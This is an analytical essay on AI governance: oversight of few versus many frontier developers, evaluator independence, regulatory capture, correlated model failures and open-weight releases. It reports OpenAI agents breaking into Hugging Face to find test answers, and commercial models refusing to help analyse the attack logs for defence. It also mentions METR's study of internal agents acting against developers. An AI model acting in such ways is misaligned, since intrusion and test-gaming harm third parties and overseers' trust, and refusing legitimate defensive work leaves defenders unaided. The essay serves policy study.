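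The same critique warns of surveillance, since governments could gain physical access to nearly everything people ask AI to do. The plan would guarantee that no records remain only for computing equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a partial guarantee for the equivalent of 100 million. The equivalent of up to 100 billion would have no such protection, so the guarantees would cover about a thousandth of the total. The plan also bans advanced open-weight models, which would otherwise let people avoid the monitored data centres. The author replied that the plan would still work without the ban and with much more private use. He conceded that terrorists would then probably engineer a pandemic eventually, but hoped that better defences would prevent the worst outcomes.

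Another participant in that discussion doubted that any plan could spread power if AI development continued. They argued that any such plan could be changed slightly so that the people carrying it out keep the power, and that those people would have good reason to prefer the changed version. The author answered that a group of governments, some of them democratic, would be far less bad than a single dictator, but agreed that advanced AI concentrates power by default. Governments could switch plans more easily if few people would notice. For example, they could quietly drop the privacy guarantees and leave the rest of the system in place. If they stopped publishing research, however, companies and scientists around the world would know within days and would still have the methods already published.

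## Are a few developers easier to oversee?

Outsiders can restrain a developer only if they know what it is doing, and supporters of a small field expect that to be easier with only a few companies to inspect. One recent inspection, METR's study of the speed-up at Anthropic, took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year's work for one person, so studying each developer twice a year would take about five people for five developers and more than fifty for fifty.

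With so few developers, one team can also examine most of the frontier at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes.

Responsibility is also clearer when the law applies to specific companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules for frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A model's danger depends partly on the software and computing power used with it, so a rule based on how the developer trained it soon goes out of date. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers as whole companies, partly because those companies' products change quickly.

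This argument depends more on the developers' size than on their number. A law could have regulators supervise three large companies closely and leave a hundred small ones alone. Oversight could therefore become easier without any developer leaving the market, as long as most stay well behind the frontier.

### State laws and the proposed federal law

Three states have passed laws aimed at large frontier developers. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

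| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

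New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and SB 53 exempts companies below the same threshold. The $1 million fine is tiny by comparison. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, or $1 million about every 13 minutes.

Anthropic supported all three laws, but in June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. He wanted a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. The power would cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse.

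Anthropic published a detailed framework with the essay. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOPs and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would also cover a well-funded laboratory with little AI revenue. Each covered developer would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator.

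In November, Amodei extended these ideas to unreleased models. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. According to Hot Air's summary, an agency could block the training itself, subject to a defined administrative process. This is a considerable change, because a law that covered only releases would not have applied to the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July.

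Congress may not pass anything so strong soon. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* notes that Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67. They would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. 80,000 Hours thinks Congress is more likely to protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents to it.

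### What the evaluators inside Anthropic can see

Amodei admitted outside evaluators to Anthropic without waiting for a law. Six METR employees now have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

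Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic likens this arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice, and predicts that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. A bank also can't dismiss its examiners, whereas *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) notes that Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR.

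The staffing problem is easy to fix when there are only a few developers. Thirty evaluators at each of five companies would be 150 people, the size of a small agency. Fixing the problem of revocable access requires a law, however many developers there are.

A harder problem is that evaluators and regulators depend on the company for their facts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons business committee, then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report.

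Anthropic could redact anything in that study that was not already public. Those terms were looser than the ones for the six embedded staff, so the redactions are a poor guide to how the newer terms will work. But Reuters, whose report CNA carries, found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

One example suggests how much an evaluator can learn from access to a developer's private reports. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was defensible,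 but it was more reassuring than the private figures.

### Capture or sincere support?

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. Officials who rely on a company for information, hire its former staff or hope to work there later may gradually come to see its interests as the public's. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

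Regulatory capture should be easier in a field with few firms, because each firm gets more of the benefit. Suppose a favourable rule is worth $1 billion to an industry and costs $200 million in lobbying. If the industry has three equal firms, each would gain $333 million and could profitably pay for all the lobbying itself. If it has ten, each would gain only $100 million, so each would wait for others to contribute.

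David Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture since October 2025, when he called its support for state laws a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry. In August 2026, Sacks compared the proposed federal regulator to the office where Americans queue for driving licences, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He expects models to wait in line for tests while China moves ahead.

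Having fewer developers would shorten the queue of models waiting to be tested but might not remove it. Google alone released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). An agency that tested one model at a time, for 30 days each, would need four months to test those four.

A company could support regulation from either motive, but the details of what it supports are more informative. A company trying to burden its challengers would want rules that applied to them, whereas Anthropic's June framework exempts most of them. Such a company would also want compliance to protect it from lawsuits. *Townhall* noted in September that Amodei had written nothing about product liability, which could cost Anthropic far more than an audit. In a November passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that obeying a safety law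 should not shield companies from liability, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules. Both positions would be expensive for Anthropic, so they are evidence of sincerity.

Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 publicly, but its support is weaker evidence because the law mostly requires the kind of disclosures Anthropic already made. In 2024 Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, an earlier California bill on catastrophic risks, because he feared its requirements would miss the most serious dangers, but a company protecting its profits might have given the same reason.

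Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators, which is evidence for the charge of regulatory capture. If they opposed a law that let a public agency assign evaluators, that would support the charge much more strongly than their requests for regulation do.

Sacks's claim about regulatory capture is a prediction, because the United States does not yet have a federal AI regulator. It would start to look right if a new agency repeatedly approved the leaders' models while delaying comparable ones from followers, or if its senior staff regularly left for the companies they had supervised.

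Sacks has faced questions about his own interests. tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv* reports that Craft Ventures, the firm he co-founded, invested in an AI start-up for government contractors in 2025, while he was a White House adviser. He has said that he and the firm sold most of their AI holdings.

### The evaluators' ties to Anthropic

Sacks's most specific charge is that METR is not independent because it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post. The American Conservative says that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. It adds that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The magazine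 also says that Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as a second evaluator.

The claim about Open Philanthropy is hard to confirm. METR does not name it among its donors, but the list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, which pass on money from several sources. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it studies.

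Sacks's charge about investors has better support. METR's list includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, according to *Townhall*. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

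Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarizes a widely shared post by the writer Kevin Bass without vouching for it. Bass alleges that Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic help to fund foundations that support METR. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said that the shares had not literally gone to his organization. Neither reply fully answers the concern. If a donor's wealth depends on Anthropic's share price, a damaging report could shrink the funds available for future grants, even if nobody gains personally.

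The American Conservative's figure for Accenture is misleading. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture *each* expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. But Anthropic does fund Accenture's work directly. This is in tension with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which lists financial independence among the things an evaluator needs. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

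METR's published work is evidence that its ties have not stopped it from criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risks from July's models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic is unlikely to have published either finding in the months before the company listed its shares. Shared assumptions are harder to rule out, because people from the same circle may overlook the same dangers.

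Replacing METR would not necessarily widen that circle. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found the same people and funders recurring across the twelve research organizations in the AI Evaluator Forum. The head of one member, Guidelight, had worked for both OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Some of this overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, where many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for one of the few companies that build them.

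Changing how evaluators get work may be easier than changing their social circle. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. An AI regulator could copy all three changes, even with only a few developers. But it would need a pool of competent evaluators, and a pollution reading is much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a company might lose control of its AI.

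### Licensing without a licensing law

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the regulator is a single point of failure in Amodei's plan. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, he says that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is a little unfair, because in June Amodei asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and wrote that neither governments nor companies could safely be trusted with advanced AI on their own. But he has not explained in detail how those safeguards would work, and the events of 2026 suggest that they would matter a great deal.

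On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes' warning and received no specific reasons. The models returned on 1 July.

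The department had used its powers over exports. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, *Lawfare* analyzed these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

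A formal licence would at least have published conditions. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the voluntary system worked. The government could publish its rules for choosing models, its time limits and its means of appeal without revealing anything useful to an attacker. There may be good reasons to keep some tests secret, such as those that describe how a model could help to attack a power station. But without the rules, time limits and means of appeal, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats a company that criticizes the president the same as one that supports him.

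This kind of influence is easier to exert over a few developers. Officials can quickly reach an informal agreement with three chief executives, and each company has a lot to lose by refusing. With thirty developers, the government would probably need written rules just to communicate what it wants, and there would be a greater chance that at least one developer would challenge those rules in court.

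The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is a more ordinary use of state power. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the commission was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

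Unlike METR, the commission can demand evidence that a company would rather not give. If the company refuses, the commission must ask a federal court to enforce the demand, so a judge can block a search for wrongdoing that lacks specific grounds. Nothing reported so far shows a political motive, and the commission approached several companies, which counts against one. But the commission is less independent than it was, because President Trump dismissed both of its Democratic members, including Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. Anthropic says the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. A president who could steer such an inquiry would therefore have some influence over the models without any new AI law.

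Sacks now fears this kind of control from the Democrats. After their election victory in November, he predicted a federal department that would refuse to approve models until developers dealt with its complaints about "disinformation". One bill under negotiation in the Senate would let the government block unsafe models but allow companies to challenge the decision in federal court. The administration Sacks advises issued the June order, and he publicly argued for it the next day. By the standard he applies to the Democrats, the Senate bill would be better than the June order.

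Governments could also reduce their dependence on the companies without gaining the power to block anything. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends only measures that avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that could be misused, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. Its proposals include better reporting on automated AI research and more technical expertise inside government. Officials who can run their own tests have less need to trust the company or its chosen evaluators.

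### Which checks need several developers

Embedded evaluators, incident reports and compulsory document requests work at least as well with three developers as with thirty. Liability suits do too, since a person harmed by a model needs only one company to sue. Other checks depend on people being able to compare a company with others or leave it for another.

METR's study of Anthropic shows how useful it can be to compare developers. On Anthropic's own version of a standard capability index, its models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4, Bot Mutiny reports. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. METR couldn't tell which, but without the rivals' models it would have had less reason to doubt the higher figure.

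A regulator doesn't need many developers to compare one against the rest. Suppose each developer's reported risk contains a random error of the same size, and the regulator compares one developer's report with the average of the others. The error in that comparison is 1.41 times the individual error with two developers, 1.22 times with three, 1.12 times with five and 1.05 times with ten, so most of the improvement comes by the fifth developer. With only two, the regulator also can't tell which is the outlier.

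Comparing developers works only if someone has inside access to several of them at once. Clubic reports that Anthropic hides its models' architecture from evaluators partly because the evaluators may also work for other developers, and that even METR staff on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work. Government inspectors bound by secrecy laws could compare the companies more freely.

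Developers also become harder to punish as their number falls. If one of three equal developers had to suspend its service, the other two would each have to take on 50 per cent more customers to replace it. With ten equal developers, the other nine would each have to take on only 11 per cent more. The American Conservative expects the leading companies to become "too big to fail" as the government builds their models into military and civilian work. The June withdrawal is evidence that this has not happened yet, because the government shut off a leading company's best models for 19 days. It may have been willing to do so partly because customers could use OpenAI's or Google's models instead.

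## Accidents, misuse and the value of having alternatives

With more developers, customers have more alternatives when a service is withdrawn, as Anthropic's was in June. But each additional developer is one more that could have an accident, have a model stolen or release something dangerous. Both effects would exist even if developers felt no pressure to race.

### The arithmetic of accidents

Suppose each developer has a 2 per cent chance of a grave accident in any year, and accidents are independent. The chance that at least one of N developers has an accident that year is then 1 − 0.98^N, which is 5.9 per cent for three developers and 18.3 per cent for ten. Ten developers would have the same combined risk as three only if each cut its yearly risk to about 0.6 per cent. Newcomers with small safety teams might well do worse than the leaders. If three developers had a yearly risk of 2 per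 cent and seven newcomers had 5 per cent, the chance of at least one accident would be 34 per cent.

Gan's main model assumes instead that, at a given speed, extra developers don't increase the total hazard. That would be true if ten companies together did only as many training runs and tests as three would, so that each had a risk of about 0.6 per cent. Scarce computing power could limit them in this way, though each newcomer would still have to learn to contain its own models.

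The size of an accident matters as well. An AI system that escapes human control endangers everyone, however small its developer, but a faulty update or a long outage mostly harms the developer's own customers. If developers are equal in size and each has a 2 per cent chance of such a failure every year, the average customer's yearly risk is also 2 per cent, regardless of the number of developers. With a single developer, a failure would hit all customers at once, about once in 50 years. With ten, a failure would hit a tenth of customers about once every five years, and those customers would have nine other suppliers.

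### Failures that happen together

Those suppliers are a useful backup only if a shared flaw doesn't make them all fail at once. In the table, each developer's yearly risk stays at 2 per cent, but the portion that comes from a shared flaw varies.

| Source of the risk | At least one of three fails | At least one of ten fails | All three fail in one year | All ten fail in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
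| Independent | 5.9% | 18.3% | 0.0008% | Almost zero |
| Half from a shared flaw | 4.0% | 10.6% | 1% | 1% |
| All from a shared flaw | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Shared flaws make accidents happen together, so fewer years have an accident, but all the systems are much more likely to fail in the same year. This lowers the total danger if one accident anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe. But it's worse for a hospital that needs a working backup, because the backup is more likely to fail along with the main system. Going from three suppliers to ten barely helps the hospital if they all share the same flaws.

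Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that it can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking.

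If two firms hire from the same pool using the same algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. Ranking the candidates independently might have corrected a mistake by the algorithm. A firm that adopts the algorithm also gets better at picking the strongest candidate, which leaves its rival a weaker pool. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, the algorithm can be good enough for each firm to prefer it whatever the other does, even though both hire worse employees on average than if neither had used it.

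*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss from monoculture in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to gravely threaten overall welfare there. But hiring a slightly weaker candidate is a mild harm compared with the one described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which warns that a few models now underpin services in health care, finance and education, so one fault can spread through all of them. The report adds that models built separately may still share weaknesses.

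### How alike are different companies' models?

The evidence suggests that different AI models make quite similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company were somewhat more alike, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

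Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had judged independently, the share would have been about 0.3 per cent.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why adding models has limited value. Let σ² be the variance of one model's errors and ρ the average correlation between two models' errors. If N models act together, the variance of their average error is

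(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as N grows, but the second part doesn't. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading decisions and looked at the portion of each trade that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. About half of a single model's variance would remain no matter how many models were averaged. On those figures, averaging three models leaves about 65 per cent of the variance and averaging ten leaves 53 per cent. The more capable two models were, the more closely their trades matched, and coming from the same company made no detectable difference.

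This similarity helped when the models were right. In a simulated market, prices followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Ross and colleagues then gave all the AI traders the same false commentary, claiming that the asset was overvalued. In a market made up only of AI traders, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. Each market contained copies of a single model, so the experiment doesn't show how much a mixture of models would have helped.

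*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By the same formula, three such models are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones. That probably overstates the problem, because some of the correlation comes from events that nobody could foresee. For example, two forecasters who answered every question with 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular flaw.

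Choosing suppliers whose models differ may be more useful than adding suppliers. Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measuring how much a compression program could shorten one model's answers by reusing patterns from another's. Pairs whose answers had less in common failed together less often on all ten sets of test questions, though the link was modest. A regulator could use such a test to check whether a hospital's backup model is really different from its main one.

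Even imperfect backups can be valuable. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people separately wrote the same program and made many of the same mistakes. In the new experiment, AI agents wrote 48 versions, and each ran on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. Yet when three versions voted on each answer, average failures fell from 387 to 131 in a million, and 68 per cent of the possible trios made no mistakes.

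### Safety set by the least careful or the best

Whether more participants make a group safer depends on how their efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished several ways they can do so. If each person on an island builds one stretch of the dyke around it, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on the least careful builder. Safety depends on the best effort when several laboratories are looking for a vaccine, because only one of them has to succeed.

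Suppose that each developer's care is a random score between 0 and 100. With three developers, the lowest score averages 25 and the highest 75. With ten, the lowest averages 9 and the highest 91. The typical developer scores 50 in both cases, but a larger field is more dangerous if safety depends on the least careful developer and safer if it depends on the most careful one.

People also adjust their efforts to each other. Nobody gains by building a stretch of dyke higher than the lowest one, so the other builders may settle for the least careful builder's standard. OpenAI's clause about relaxing its safeguards if a rival does so follows similar reasoning. When only the best effort counts, most people leave the work to whoever has the most to gain. Hirshleifer found that effort falls further short in this second case.

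Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied the distinction to computer security. When reliability depends on the least careful participant and people's costs differ, adding participants makes the system less reliable, because the group is more likely to include someone for whom care is very expensive. If all participants are identical, adding more makes no difference. A minimum standard that brought careless developers up to the level of the rest could therefore achieve much of what removing them would. Varian also shows that making developers pay for the damage isn't generally enough in this case. Courts have to set a standard of care and hold liable those who fall short of it.

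### The unilateralist's curse

A larger field can also do harm even when every member is careful and means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member goes ahead only if it believes the step would do more good than harm. Because everyone's estimate contains some error, the most optimistic member can take a harmful step even if all the others decide against it.

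If each member has a chance p of wrongly thinking a harmful step is good, the chance that at least one of N members takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of their examples, the true value of the step is −1 and errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so p is 16 per cent. The chance that at least one member takes the step is then 40 per cent with three members, 50 per cent with four and 82 per cent with ten.

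The members can reduce the curse by sharing their evidence before anyone acts, or by acting only when the case looks much better than break-even. In a version where good and bad steps are equally likely beforehand, four members who can't talk should each take a step only if they estimate its value to be at least about 1, which is as far above break-even as the average bad-looking example was below it. Developers who draw on the same research tend to make the same misjudgements, which makes the curse weaker for them than the formula suggests but also makes them more likely to be wrong together.

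By the same calculation, a larger group is more likely to take a good step that needs only one willing member, such as warning the public about a flaw. The curse reverses when everyone's consent is needed, because a single mistaken refusal can block a useful agreement.

### Sorting the dangers

The table applies these ideas to the main ways in which AI could cause or prevent harm.

| Danger or defence | What mostly decides the outcome | Effect of more developers |
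|---|---|---|
| Accident that spreads to everyone | The least careful developer | Harmful |
| Outage at one supplier | Whether the others have the same flaw | Helpful if they differ |
| Theft of a powerful model | The least secure developer | Harmful |
| Biological misuse | The least restricted capable model | Harmful |
| Finding weaknesses in software | The best effort | Helpful |
| Installing the repairs | Each organisation that uses the software | Little direct effect |

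A thief needs to steal a model from only one developer, so the risk of theft rises with the number of developers. If each developer had a leading model stolen once every 12 years on average, three developers together would lose one every four years, and ten would lose one about every 14 months. This risk applies only to models near the frontier, because thieves don't need to steal models that are freely available.

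Biological misuse also depends on the least restricted model that is good enough to help. In August 2025, OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the practical knowledge that dangerous laboratory work requires. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Making a weapon is harder than answering questions because it also takes materials and skill.

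### Alternatives that nobody can withdraw

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sees the concentration of model suppliers as a possible risk to the whole financial system. Insurers have a similar worry, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). They can absorb a large loss at one client but can't easily price a fault in a model that many clients use. The paper notes that a regulator's order to withdraw a model would have the same effect as a fault.

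According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), most developers of AI applications keep a backup from a different supplier ready to take over if their main supplier fails. Three or four suppliers are enough for this to protect them well from an outage, but it protects them less from a flaw that all the leading models share.

Open-weight models offer another alternative, because no company or government can switch them off. Outside researchers can examine and modify them, and people who maintain less popular software can adapt them to problems that large suppliers neglect. But *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that each release is irreversible, that users can remove the safeguards, and that developers can't easily watch for misuse. It concludes that nobody should publish the weights of a model able to create weapons of mass destruction. The unilateralist's curse makes this harder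 to ensure when there are many developers, because only one has to misjudge the risk and release such a model, and nobody can then reverse the release.

The strength of that argument depends on whom a developer delays by keeping its model's weights secret. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, distinguishes between sophisticated attackers, opportunists and defenders. Sophisticated attackers can steal a model, copy it through distillation or use a foreign equivalent. In Commey's main example, they need about 13 months on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders need about 17. After a year of secrecy, 39 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would still lack a comparable model.

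An open release would therefore give access to a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers. It would also help almost every opportunist, since they have few other ways to get a powerful model. These waiting times are assumptions, and in Commey's fuller model each of four policies, from strict control to unrestricted release, is best for some assumed values. The case for secrecy is strong if opportunists can do catastrophic harm, as they might with a biological weapon. It is weaker for software security, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws.

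One compromise is to give defenders a new model before everyone else. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) found that this was the developer's best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of its simulations. But the head start can end early if another developer releases a similar model. Suppose that defenders need three months on average to install protection and that the model is released publicly after six months. With Commey's waiting time for attackers, a defender has a 74 per cent chance of finishing before attackers get the model or a substitute. If extra developers doubled the rate at which attackers found substitutes, the chance would fall to 64 per cent.

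### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in, in which OpenAI's agents searched for the answers to a test, shows both sides of this. OpenAI (2026) had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure what they could do. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July.

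By then, Hugging Face had found and stopped the intruders without knowing whose they were. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first asked leading commercial models to analyse the records of the attack. The models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, which helped them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They ran it on the company's own computers, so the stolen passwords in the records were not sent outside the company.

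Having more developers would probably have increased the risk of such an accident. Any company that tests such agents can let them escape, and the danger depends most on the least careful one. We can't estimate from one incident how often this would happen. Better containment during tests would reduce the risk without removing any developer, and OpenAI says it has since tightened its controls.

Having an alternative clearly helped in the response, but only because the supplier had different rules. Another closed model with similar safeguards would have been no use. It is unclear how many companies' models refused, since Hugging Face mentions several providers and Fortune (2026) mentions one. Hugging Face also didn't need the world's most capable model. A slowdown that left followers in business would have preserved this alternative, but the ban on Chinese models that the White House hinted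 at later that month would have removed it.

The programmer Simon Willison considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to protect. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, was more cautious. It recommended that defenders have a capable model of their own ready, but said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for trusted defenders. If developers had arranged such access in advance, Hugging Face might not have needed an open-weight model, but it would have had to send its records to an outside company.

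### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and were keeping their methods secret. The companies say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The US National Security Agency nevertheless called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*).

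Cryptography is a monoculture, since much of the internet relies on a few algorithms and a flaw in one of them reaches almost everyone. An existing alternative based on different mathematics limits the damage, but alternatives need testing too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no working systems, so Anthropic could publish the details. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026) the next day, called this an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing replacements for current algorithms.

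Only one developer needs to find a weakness for it to be discovered, so having a second made discovery more likely. It also gave the government a second source of evidence. The two discoveries also suggest that others could soon follow. If each company had only an independent 10 per cent chance of finding such a weakness this year, the chance that both would was 1 per cent, compared with 49 per cent if each had a 70 per cent chance. The companies haven't disclosed whether they found the same weaknesses, but evidently neither needed exceptional luck to find one.

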